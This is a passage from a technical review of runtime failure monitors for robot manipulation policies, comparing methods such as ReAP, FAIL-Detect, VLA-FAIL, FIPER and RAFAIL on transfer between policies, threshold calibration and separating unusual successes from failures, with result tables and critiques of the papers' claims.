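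*ReAP* tested its monitor on the same ten LIBERO tasks with two policies, training on each and testing on the other. One part of the monitor scores the current camera images. Another predicts the images that will follow the proposed actions and scores that prediction. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. In each direction, the team trained the monitor on 300 rollouts of one policy, set its thresholds from 50 more successful rollouts of that policy, and tested it on 150 rollouts of the other. They refitted nothing for the new policy, but they did match the length of the prediction to the number of actions that policy proposes at a time.

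The comparison includes RoboMeter, a larger model pretrained on many robot recordings to estimate how far a task has progressed. The team fine-tuned it on their own rollouts and set it to raise an alarm when estimated progress fell below what successful rollouts had reached by that time. The table gives balanced accuracy, which for the baselines is averaged over five false alarm targets.

| Monitor | Move | Own baseline | After the move | Loss |
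|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | OpenVLA to π0 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.047 |
| ReAP | π0 to OpenVLA | 0.770 | 0.676 | 0.094 |
| RoboMeter | OpenVLA to π0 | 0.831 | 0.786 | 0.045 |
| RoboMeter | π0 to OpenVLA | 0.739 | 0.685 | 0.054 |

These losses are far smaller than the one from ACT to π0.5. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and ReAP lost about 13% of its accuracy above that level in one direction and 35% in the other. The smaller losses are close to the sampling error, which is about 0.03 to 0.04 for a balanced accuracy measured on 150 rollouts.

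The baselines also explain most of the gap between π0 and OpenVLA. After the move, ReAP scored 14 points higher on π0 than on OpenVLA, but π0 is almost 10 points easier to monitor even without a move. The loss from moving differs by less than 5 points between the two policies. The monitor moved from OpenVLA to π0 also scored higher than the one that stayed on OpenVLA.

RoboMeter lost less accuracy than ReAP when moved to OpenVLA, and the two were equally accurate on OpenVLA. ReAP had learned more from π0's rollouts, but some of what it learned applied only to π0.

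The team's main measure also rewards early alarms. Each failure scores the share of the attempt remaining when the alarm sounded, or zero if there was no alarm. The measure averages the mean score over failures with the share of successes that raised no alarm. On this measure, ReAP fell from 0.780 to 0.746 on π0 and from 0.701 to 0.629 on OpenVLA. The alarms therefore kept most of their timeliness, at least between these two policies.

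### Monitors that see only the actions

A monitor that doesn't use the camera images can't be affected by how unfamiliar a scene looks, but it depends completely on how the policy moves. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the disagreement between successive plans, as Agia and colleagues also do, and the overall size of the planned movements. A small network combines these two measurements with the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed and a numerical encoding of the task description.

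Huang and colleagues trained this monitor on GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, using simulated kitchen tasks with up to 50 rollouts each. They then applied it unchanged to π0.5 in the same simulator, where AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across six task categories. A monitor trained on π0.5 reached 0.70 on tasks it had trained on and 0.74 on new ones. If the categories are about equally hard, the loss is between roughly 0 and 0.16. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two signals capture a failure signature that doesn't depend on the policy. That seems too strong, because AUROC was as low as 0.58 and they tested transfer only from GR00T to π0.5.

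All of these figures use only the first quarter of each attempt, so they look worse than Foresight's for reasons unrelated to transfer. In a related experiment with GR00T, the AUROC was 0.77 on the first quarter and 0.99 on whole attempts. The higher figure may depend heavily on attempt length, since the network has access to the elapsed time.

In a small real-robot test, Huang and colleagues moved the GR00T policy from a simulated arm to a humanoid robot and kept the alarm threshold set in simulation. The monitor was right in 11 of 24 attempts, which is no better than tossing a coin. A monitor that reads the policy's internal activations was right in 5, and another that checks whether successive plans agree was right in 1. The test changed the robot, not the policy, so it provides little evidence about policy transfer in particular.

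*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) measured how well each of several simple motion signals separated failures from successes in three policies. It did not move a fitted monitor between policies, but its results show which signals a monitor could carry over. VQ-BeT chooses movements from a learned list of discrete codes, while Diffusion Policy produces continuous movements by gradually removing noise from a random plan. Both had to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation. ACT controlled two simulated arms that had to pass a cube between them. The table gives AUROC for whole attempts, with 100 each for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 for ACT.

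| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the action changes sign | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of successive changes in action | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Share of slow movement in the signal | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals were associated with failure in all three policies, probably because a robot that moves back and forth isn't making progress. On the same task with the same starting positions, jerk was very informative about failure for VQ-BeT but useless for Diffusion Policy. VQ-BeT fails with jerky, oscillating movements, while Diffusion Policy more often fails smoothly, by stalling. A monitor trained on VQ-BeT to rely on jerk would therefore miss many of Diffusion Policy's failures. Its threshold would also be wrong, since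 VQ-BeT's average jerk is 2.7 times Diffusion Policy's.

Gupta describes jerk as becoming less informative as policies go from discrete to continuous actions, with ACT in between. The ACT figures are weak evidence for this trend, because the task and the robot changed along with the policy. The comparison between the other two policies is sound. Jerk works on all three policies, but that is not enough to call it a "universal" predictor, as Gupta does.

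### One design on four policies

Some monitors work on many policies because engineers refit them each time. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested one on the VLAs OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5. The monitor measures how much of the policy's visual attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the gripper and everything else. It then compares how attention changes over time with a successful reference attempt at the same task, and can stretch or compress time so that a slow attempt still matches a fast one. If attention stays too far from the reference for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot.

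The tests used ten simulated kitchen tasks with 13 rewordings of each instruction, which made the policies fail to different degrees.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Fitted threshold factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 1.99 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 1.79 |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 2.83 |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 2.04 |

Darwish and colleagues got good results for all four policies, but they fitted the monitor separately to each one, so the results don't measure transfer. For each policy, they recorded ten new reference attempts and used that policy's own successes to estimate the normal course of each task, the normal variation around it, and the factor by which an attempt may exceed that variation. The design, the 5% target for false stops, the three-second rule and the two-second settling period at the start were the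 same for all four. Nobody ran the monitor fitted to UniVLA on π0.5, so we don't know how much accuracy would be lost.

The test does show that this kind of signal remains useful across policies when it can use each policy's own successes. That isn't true of every signal. A measure of the policy's uncertainty about its actions caught 15% of OpenVLA's failures, 60% of UniVLA's and 91% of π0.5's under the same stopping rule, which was again recalibrated for each policy.

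### Why the direction matters

A monitor can transfer well from policy A to policy B but badly from B to A. This can happen when A's rollouts include nearly everything B does, along with much that B never does. A monitor trained on A then encounters little new behavior when it is used on B, while one trained on B has to judge many situations that were not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion from their results, and it fits the earlier explanation of why monitors misjudge new policies.

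A policy that succeeds less often can be the better one to train a monitor on. On the robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19% of its attempts, compared with 35% for ACT and 41% for SmolVLA. In the ReAP tests, OpenVLA succeeded 54% of the time and π0 80%, and the monitor trained on OpenVLA lost less accuracy. A policy that fails often gives a classifier more failures to learn from, and perhaps more kinds of failure. But two pairs of policies are too few to establish this, and the policies in each pair also differ in many other ways.

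Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide some further evidence in *FARM* that the breadth of the training data matters. Their monitor is a small classifier that takes as input the internal state of an unchanged robot world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. They trained one version on 350 simulated rollouts and another on a different set of 446, then applied both to real robots running other policies. As a baseline, they trained the 350-rollout version further on rollouts from each real robot. The table gives AUROC.

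| Robot and policy | Test rollouts | Trained on 350 | Trained on 446 | Retrained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPER X, VLA-JEPA | 100 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| SO-101, in-house policy | 70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Franka, π0-FAST-DROID | 778 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The larger set transferred better every time. Broader data also helped in a separate test within simulation, where training on seven tasks instead of one raised the average AUROC per task from 0.63 to 0.85. But the real-robot tests involved a move from simulation to reality and changed the robot, cameras and tasks as well as the policy, so the losses can't be attributed to the policy alone.

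The scores on the PIPER X are also high because the problem was easier. Pei and colleagues scored only the last recorded frame on the PIPER X and only the last 0.7 seconds on the SO-101, when the outcome may already be visible. They used the highest score over the whole attempt, as a working monitor would, only on the Franka. The Franka test was also by far the largest, and both transferred versions performed close to chance on it.

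### From a person to a learned policy

In all of these policy swaps, the source policy was a learned one. ACT, π0.5 and SmolVLA differ, but all plan short blocks of movement from camera images and can get stuck repeating a mistake. A human operator probably differs from each of them more than they differ from one another, particularly in how often an attempt recovers after something goes wrong. It would be risky to assume that a monitor fitted to a person would lose the same 5 to 9 points that ReAP lost between two VLAs.

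*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) comes closer to this comparison but does not isolate it. It collects 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, including policy rollouts, ordinary human teleoperation, and failures that people staged or edited in afterwards. It tests 13 vision-language models, which take images and text, on whether each finished attempt had succeeded. The best model reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77.

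Guardian, one of five models built specifically to detect robot failures, scored 0.85 and 0.74 on two data sources that its developers had created, but averaged about 0.60 on the other eleven sources that contained both successes and failures. Navasardyan and colleagues compared the specialist models with the general models they were built from wherever they could, and the specialist did worse every time. Training on one collection of failures had apparently made these models worse at recognizing failures elsewhere.

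Some of the hardest recordings came from human operators. No model scored above 0.60 on one set of teleoperated assembly attempts. But success in tasks such as fitting small parts together depends on contact that a camera can hardly see, so the difficulty may have nothing to do with whether a person or a policy controlled the robot. To separate the effect of the operator from that of the task, a person and a learned policy would have to attempt the same tasks on the same robot with the same cameras, and both would have to fail often enough to train a monitor on each.

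## How well do monitors trained only on successful demonstrations work?

Demonstrations are the easiest training data to get for a failure monitor, because anyone who trains a policy by imitation already has them and collecting them doesn't require a robot to fail. Failure data takes more work to collect; Xu and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that needed about 2,000 attempts, roughly two hours of robot data, from a robot that reset its own scene.

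In published tests, monitors fitted to demonstrations catch many failures, although one would expect them to misjudge a learned policy because it doesn't behave like its demonstrator. But most of these monitors use demonstrations only to fit the score, and set the alarm threshold using the policy's own successful runs.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues tried nine scores for their method, FAIL-Detect. Six come from neural networks trained on the same human demonstrations as the policy. These networks take as input the robot's state and the policy's compressed version of the camera images, and two also take the planned actions. Retraining the policy changes the compressed images, so the scores need refitting even if the demonstrations stay the same.

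One of the six is random network distillation, the score built from a frozen network and a second network that learns to copy it. If g is the frozen network and f the copy, the score for observation o and planned actions a is

‖g(o, a) − f(o, a)‖².

The frozen network has random weights, so its outputs are arbitrary targets. The copy can learn to match them near the demonstrations but will probably fail to match them elsewhere.

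Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, uses flow matching, a technique for turning data into random noise and back. In training, they mix each demonstration observation o with random noise z. The mixture is o + s(z − o), where s runs from 0 (all observation) to 1 (all noise), and a network f learns to predict z − o from it. At run time they take a single step from the new observation,

ẑ = o + f(o, 0),

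and use the squared length ‖ẑ‖² as the score. Their reasoning is that familiar observations turn into typical noise and unfamiliar ones into improbable noise, which lies further from zero.

With a single step, the network's input is just the observation o, because the mixture at s = 0 contains no z. Since z is zero on average, the best prediction of z − o is −o, which makes ẑ exactly zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every demonstration observation a score of zero, and a high score means that the network failed to output −o. This makes logpZO close to random network distillation, because both measure a network's error on a known function that it learned only from demonstrations.

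The other three scores don't require training a network. One measures how smooth the planned movements are, and another measures the distance to the nearest of 64 clusters of demonstration observations. Agia and colleagues introduced the third, which measures how much successive plans disagree.

For the time-varying threshold, Xu and colleagues run the trained policy and split the successful rollouts into two groups. They use the first group to compute the average score μ_t at each time step and a scale w_t, which can be larger where successful scores vary more. For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest value of (score − μ_t)/w_t across its time steps. They then choose h so that about 95% of these largest values lie below it, and set the threshold to μ_t + h·w_t.

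In simulation, there were about 750 to 990 successful rollouts per task for the main policy. On the real robot there were only 17 to 30, which often left fewer than the 19 calibration rollouts needed to guarantee a 5% false alarm rate.

### Which scores did best?

The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as fitting a nut over a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot: folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions. In simulation, they abruptly raised the camera by 10 cm partway through the task. On the real robot, they pulled the towel out of place, started with it crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or supplied a green cleaning cloth after training on white and gray ones.

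Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot when the best score was picked separately for each test. These figures are optimistic, because an engineer has to pick the score in advance. The most consistent score was logpZO, which ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons across eight simulated settings and two measures of accuracy, and first in nine or ten (the paper gives both numbers). Random network distillation ranked in the top three in 10 and first in two.

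Part of logpZO's lead depends on the second measure, a weighted accuracy. This is the policy's success rate times the share of failures caught, plus the policy's failure rate times the share of successes not flagged. One of the simulated policies succeeded 98% of the time, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 98%. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO does especially well on this measure, while random network distillation performs more evenly on successes and failures.

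The real-robot results also favor logpZO, but they are noisy. Some test sets contained two failures among 20 rollouts, so catching one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

The threshold can matter as much as the score. On the nut task, where a successful attempt lasts about 151 steps, the plan-disagreement score took an average of 352 steps to raise an alarm with its original fixed threshold and 119 with the time-varying threshold.

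A threshold set under normal conditions still worked in simulation after the camera moved. On the real robot, most scores did worse in the changed scenes, and some flagged nearly every success as a failure. The policy sometimes still completed the task, but often slowly or jerkily, and these successes scored higher than ordinary ones. Thresholds set on successes from the changed scene worked better. Xu and colleagues suggest that slow or jerky successes should perhaps count as failures, which would make many of the false alarms correct. That may be more reasonable for a surgical robot than for one that folds towels.

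### VLA-FAIL

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine a familiarity score with a check on the policy's plans in *VLA-FAIL*. They fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on 100 demonstrations for each of six real tasks, including stacking blocks, filling a drawer and working in a toy kitchen. These VLAs plan 20 or 30 actions at a time. Just before its final layer, the network represents each planned action as 1,024 numbers, called features. The features depend partly on the random noise from which the VLA builds its plan, so the monitor always uses the same noise sample.

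After fine-tuning, Seligmann and colleagues run the VLA once over all the demonstrations. For each position i in the plan, they compute the mean μ_i of the features and their covariance Σ_i, a table of how the features vary together. If f_i(o) are the features for a new observation o, the score is

max over i of (f_i(o) − μ_i)ᵀ (Σ_i + λI)⁻¹ (f_i(o) − μ_i),

where λ is a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The expression inside the maximum is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each departure from the mean relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another, independent of it, a standard deviation of 3. A shift of 0.3 adds 9 to the score if it occurs in the first feature and 0.01 if it occurs in the second.

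The check on the plans doesn't use the demonstrations. Like the score of Agia and colleagues, it measures how much successive plans disagree, but it uses only the plan the robot follows instead of a large sample at every step. It divides the disagreement by the range of the planned movement, since a one-centimeter error matters more in a slow, precise movement, and then smooths the result over time.

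The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. If each threshold allows 5% false alarms, alarming on either one can produce up to 10%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* requires both of its scores to be high, so fewer unusual successes are flagged as failures.

Both VLA-FAIL thresholds are set from 20 successes of the deployed policy. With a 5% target, the conformal rule picks the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual success can make the threshold far too high. On the block-stacking task, the familiarity score ranked failures above successes fairly well, but at its threshold it caught only 7% of X-VLA's failures and 3% of π0.5's. On the drawer task, the combined monitor wrongly flagged a third of π0.5's successes.

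For results that don't depend on the threshold, Seligmann and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are correct over all possible detection rates. Random guessing scores roughly the policy's failure rate, which the table includes for comparison. The figures are averages over the six real tasks and over four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes.

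| Policy and tasks | Failure rate | Familiarity score | Plan agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, real | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, real | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| X-VLA, simulated | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On average, the plan check is slightly more accurate alone than when combined with the familiarity score, which is fitted to demonstrations. (The plan check had a small advantage on the real tasks, because Seligmann and colleagues tuned part of it on successes also used for testing.) But the familiarity score did better when a policy repeated the same action endlessly or fell back on default movements that didn't fit the scene, and it often raised the alarm earlier.

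Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination works well on nearly all tasks. The kitchen task with π0.5 is a large exception. The plan check reached 0.99 there, but the combination reached only 0.74 because the familiarity score was poor and varied a lot with the choice of noise sample.

On the real tasks, three familiarity scores computed on the same features (Mahalanobis distance, random network distillation and logpZO) averaged between 0.90 and 0.92 for X-VLA and between 0.72 and 0.76 for π0.5. The choice of features made a much larger difference than the choice of score. For example, random network distillation fell from 0.73 to 0.49 on π0.5 when the noise sample was no longer fixed. The Mahalanobis distance is the easiest of the three to maintain, since a new policy needs only another pass over the demonstrations, which takes a little over an hour.

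Neither part of VLA-FAIL reliably catches a policy that confidently stops or carries out the wrong instruction, because the features look normal and successive plans agree.

### A monitor that has only seen a person at work

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used human data for every step. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered a two-armed robot as it handled cables in a data center. The team trained and validated a small world model on 83 successful attempts. The model predicts a range of possibilities for the next moment from recent gripper-camera images, the robot's state and the motor commands. The monitor's score is the width of that range, which tends to grow in situations unlike the training data.

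Seven more good attempts were used to calibrate the threshold, and another seven were used for testing, along with nine failures, mostly dropped cables. The monitor correctly classified 87.9% of the good attempts and 95.1% of the failures, averaged over 32 ways of dividing the good attempts between calibration and testing. logpZO, trained on the same data, reached 86.8% and 91.3%. With only nine failures, the difference in failure detection is about a third of one failure, so the two methods performed about equally well.

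The average false alarm rate was 12.1%, close to the 12.5% that theory predicts. For a target of 15%, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest of seven scores, which a new success from the same source would exceed one time in eight. However, the false alarm rate had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across different splits of the data, so any single set of seven scores could give a very poor threshold.

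One failed attempt also shows that a familiarity score can return to normal after a failure. The score is higher in less familiar situations, so it rose during several abandoned grasps, which were harmless but rare in the training data. It rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, then fell back to normal once the cable was out of view, because an empty gripper is familiar. A monitor like this has to keep its alarm on after the score drops.

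Ward and colleagues warn that their false alarm guarantee doesn't strictly hold if the surroundings, the operator's behavior, the sensors or the hardware change, and they recommend recalibration during long deployments. Replacing the operator with a learned policy would probably change the behavior more than bringing in a new operator would. For the cable task, they leave autonomous policies to future work. In a separate simulated test, they trained and tested the monitor on rollouts from a single learned policy, so in neither experiment did they train a monitor on a person's demonstrations and then use it on a policy.

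### What if the threshold also comes from demonstrations?

FAIL-Detect, VLA-FAIL and the surgical monitor of Huang and colleagues all fit a familiarity score to demonstrations and set its threshold using the policy's successful runs. Setting the threshold this way corrects for part of the mismatch between demonstrator and policy. If the policy's way of moving raises every score by about the same amount, the threshold rises too, and the false alarm rate stays near its target.

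Resetting the threshold using the new policy's successes doesn't help where the monitor scores failures below successes. If the policy succeeds in many different ways, some successes will score high and raise the threshold, so the monitor will miss more failures. Resetting also takes robot time, since someone must run the policy and confirm at least 20 successes for each task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a guarantee on detecting failures would require failed rollouts as well.

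A threshold set without the policy's own successful runs can be too low or too high, and an engineer can't tell which to expect without running the policy. Agia and colleagues report that detectors calibrated on demonstrations mistook successful policy rollouts for failures. A likely reason is that a policy's plans are unusually consistent on recordings it trained on, so the threshold ends up too low. In the surgical tests, a threshold set from the demonstrations would probably have been too high.

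Timing is another difficulty. Rolland and colleagues object that FAIL-Detect's time-varying threshold assumes a steady pace. If the threshold came from demonstrations, a policy slower than the operator would still be reaching for an object when the threshold for placing it took effect. Rolland and colleagues instead match each image to the most similar moment in the demonstrations. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because their tasks vary in length.

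In the soldering test, where Rolland and colleagues used demonstrations both to fit the score and to set the threshold, logpZO reached an AUROC of 0.83 over single frames. A score fitted to a person's demonstrations can therefore rank a learned policy's frames well, but the AUROC doesn't measure how well the threshold worked.

### Long tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared Foresight with FAIL-Detect and random network distillation on three sets of simulated tasks. Both alternatives did poorly on the longest tasks, which were household chores from BEHAVIOR-1K. Both used the VLA's internal features instead of images and were fitted to the deployed policy's own successes, so their poor results can't come from a mismatch between demonstrator and policy.

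The table gives AUROC. The third column is for a monitor that uses only each task's failure rate, calculated from the published success rates.

| Tasks | Average steps in a success | Task difficulty alone | FAIL-Detect | Random network distillation | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

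Zhang and colleagues point out that BEHAVIOR-1K tasks are longer than those the earlier methods were designed for. Length probably makes detection harder, since a long attempt offers more chances for a harmless spike in the score. But FAIL-Detect's decline may have little to do with length. Its AUROC is 0.04 above the task-difficulty figure on all three benchmarks, and on BEHAVIOR-1K the team collected equal numbers of successes and failures for each task, so task difficulty doesn't help predict failure there.

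A familiarity score can unintentionally reflect task difficulty. If the policy rarely completes a task, such as the moka pot task in LIBERO-Long, a score fitted to successes has almost no examples of it. All rollouts of that task may therefore look unfamiliar, and nearly all of them are failures. Random network distillation, which also uses the planned actions, beats task difficulty more clearly on the two longer benchmarks, by 0.16 and 0.15.

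## How can a monitor tell unusual success from failure?

A familiarity score measures how closely a rollout resembles earlier successes, but an engineer wants an alarm only when the task is failing. An alarm based on this score correctly stays silent for familiar successes and goes off for unfamiliar failures, but it also misses familiar failures and flags unfamiliar successes.

| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
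|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | No alarm, correct | No alarm, failure missed |
| Looks unfamiliar | False alarm | Alarm, correct |

A monitor trained on ACT can mistake π0.5's detour of picking up the banana before the toy lion for a failure, because the detour is unusual even though it succeeds. The monitor can also miss a repetition loop, because each approach in the loop looks ordinary. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because a higher threshold raises fewer false alarms on unusual successes but misses more failures. The monitor needs a second source of information, or a better choice of what to compare.

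### What a second signal buys

Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts succeed, 20 of them in unfamiliar ways, and 20 fail, 16 of them in unfamiliar ways. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar rollout catches 16 of the 20 failures but also flags 20 of the 80 successes, a false alarm rate of 25%. Suppose a second signal fires on 90% of the unfamiliar failures and 20% of the unfamiliar successes. If the monitor flags only the unfamiliar rollouts on which this signal also fires, then on average it catches 14.4 failures, 1.6 fewer than before, and flags 4 successes, which lowers the false alarm rate to 5%.

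The monitor could instead raise an alarm when either signal fires. The result then also depends on how often the second signal fires on familiar rollouts. The table uses assumed rates of 50% for familiar failures and 20% for familiar successes.

| Alarm when | Failures caught (of 20) | Successes flagged (of 80) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 16 | 20 | 77.5% |
| Second signal fires | 16.4 | 16 | 81% |
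| Both | 14.4 | 4 | 83.5% |
| Either | 18 | 32 | 75% |

The "either" rule catches two familiar failures that no familiarity score could catch, but it flags 40% of the successes. Compared with the "both" rule, it raises about eight more false alarms for each additional failure it catches. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a robot that works next to people, but probably isn't for one that sorts fruit.

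The advantage of the "both" rule depends mainly on how often the second signal fires on unusual successes. If it fired on 80% of them instead of 20%, the monitor would flag 16 successes instead of 4, and the second signal would prevent few false alarms. This could easily happen, because a policy in an unfamiliar scene may plan hesitantly and still complete the task.

### Unfamiliar scenes and undecided plans

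*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a monitor that follows the "both" rule. Its first signal comes from random network distillation on the policy's compressed observations. The second measures the policy's uncertainty about its next action.

The spread of the policy's plans would be a poor measure of this. A policy trained on varied demonstrations may pass an obstacle on the left in half its plans and on the right in the rest. These plans are far apart, but both routes lead to success. FIPER therefore uses entropy, which depends on how many different places the plans lead to and hardly at all on how far apart those places are.

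At each decision, FIPER draws a batch of plans for the same observation, between 30 and 256 in the tests. For each future step i in the plans, it divides the space of gripper positions into cells and computes p_ic, the share of plans that put the gripper in cell c. The action-chunk entropy score is

−Σ_i Σ_c p_ic · log₂ p_ic.

With 32 plans, a future step adds 0 bits to the score if all the plans fall in one cell, 5 bits if each falls in its own cell, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two cells, however far apart those cells are. A choice between left and right therefore raises the score much less than scattered plans do.

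FIPER adds up each signal over the policy's most recent decisions and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. When it used only the current decision, it flagged most successes as failures. When it added up scores from the start of the rollout, as Agia and colleagues do, alarms came much later, and the totals separated failures from successes mainly because failed rollouts lasted longer.

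The team tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. They fitted it to the policy's own successes, 50 per simulated task and 10 per real one, then changed conditions such as the block size or the rope's starting position. The table compares the two rules under three ways of setting the thresholds, averaged over the five tasks.

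| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are high | Conformal, varies over time | 72% | 16% | 0.78 |
| Both are high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Both are high | Simple, varies over time | 91% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Either is high | Conformal, varies over time | 98% | 82% | 0.58 |
| Either is high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 0.68 |
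| Either is high | Simple, varies over time | 100% | 95% | 0.53 |

Even when each rule uses its best threshold, requiring both signals scores 0.78, compared with 0.68 for requiring either one. The "either" rule raises alarms earlier, after 20% of the maximum rollout length instead of 30%.

The paper's main results use the simple threshold, which flags about a third of all successes and has no false alarm guarantee. The conformal thresholds have a guarantee, but their false alarm rates were 13% and 16%, while the targets averaged 5.5%. The altered scenes probably account for much of the excess. The team also fitted the familiarity score and set its threshold on the same rollouts, which tends to make the threshold too low for new rollouts.

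Adding the familiarity signal to the entropy score raised average balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.78, but this may overstate its benefit. On the three simulated tasks, accuracy with and without the signal differed by only about 0.01. The improvement came from the real tasks, where accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for the pretzel and from 0.80 to 0.96 for the chair. Each real task had only 20 test rollouts.

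The team also sorted the rollouts by outcome and by whether the scene had been altered. Averaged over all tasks, both signals were higher for failures in ordinary scenes than for successes in altered ones, which is the order a monitor needs. But a signal can be higher on average for failures and still cause many false alarms. A monitor based on the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar observations flagged 76% of the successes, even though that distance was higher on average for failures.

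### When either alarm is enough

A year earlier, Agia and colleagues used the "either" rule with good results in a monitor called Sentinel. It combines their plan-disagreement score, which catches erratic behavior, with a vision-language model that checks for lack of progress, and neither signal measures familiarity. The model receives the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing.

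One of their simulated tests had two mobile robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with boxes of the usual dimensions and in 41% with altered ones. Three familiarity scores flagged every success with an altered box. Plan disagreement flagged only 7% of these successes and caught 99% of the failures. The test put the familiarity scores at a disadvantage, because the team summed all scores over the whole rollout and an oddly shaped box adds to the sum at every step. Familiarity did fairly well on another task, pushing a T-shaped block, where unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure.

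Plan disagreement misses a policy whose plans are consistent but wrong. In tests made up mainly of such failures, it caught 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real chair-pushing task with 10 successes and 10 failures, plan disagreement caught 8 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and together they caught all 10 with one false alarm.

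Raising an alarm when either signal fires works for Sentinel because each signal doesn't fire on about nine in ten successes and the two catch different failures. FIPER's signals each fire on many successes, so the same rule adds their false alarms together.

The vision-language model needs video. When it received a single image, it classified every rollout in the box test as a failure. It was also slow, taking 14 seconds on average to respond in 2024, and in the box test its alarms came 6 to 14 seconds after those from plan disagreement. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) keeps Sentinel's formulation of the problem but uses a lightweight monitor trained on a VLA's internal activations. This monitor takes little compute to run, but an engineer would have to refit it for a policy with different activations.

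### Familiarity of the parts that matter

Another approach keeps the familiarity score but applies it only to the parts of the scene the task depends on. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) does this with pairs of objects. When a robot pours from a cup into a bowl, for example, the gripper's position relative to the cup matters first and the cup's position relative to the bowl matters later, while a box in the background is irrelevant throughout.

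Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model lists the objects involved in the task, and the monitor treats every pair of objects as a relationship. The model then compares pairs of short clips from the demonstrations and judges in which clip each relationship matters more and which clip is further along in the task. Small networks turn these comparisons into numerical labels for importance and progress in every frame, and the policy learns to predict the labels along with its actions. At run time, a separate random network distillation score for each relationship measures how unfamiliar its 3D shape is at the current stage of the task. The monitor raises an alarm if a relationship's score passes its threshold and its predicted importance, which runs from 0 to 1, is above 0.5.

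The experiment is also one of the few direct tests of a monitor fitted to human demonstrations and then used on a learned policy. Schneider and colleagues used the same 12 teleoperated demonstrations per task to fit the scores and set the thresholds, then tested them on 178 rollouts of a policy trained on those demonstrations. The policy failed in 135 of the rollouts. The tasks were to put an object in a bowl, set a fallen cup upright and pour a ball from a cup. The researchers varied the placement of the objects and added unrelated ones to the background.

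| Monitor | Failures caught (of 135) | Successes flagged (of 43) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFAIL | 79 | 5 | 73.4% |
| RAFAIL without the importance check | 116 | 30 | 58.1% |
| Action-chunk entropy alone | 63 | 7 | 65.2% |
| Random network distillation | 51 | 9 | 58.4% |
| logpZO | 35 | 10 | 51.3% |
| FIPER | 6 | 0 | 52.2% |

The importance check removed 25 of 30 false alarms and 37 correct ones. This trade was good overall but varied by task. On pouring, the check removed correct alarms but no false ones. On the bowl task, RAFAIL caught only a third of the failures. Schneider and colleagues note that small errors in position may still look like a normal relationship.

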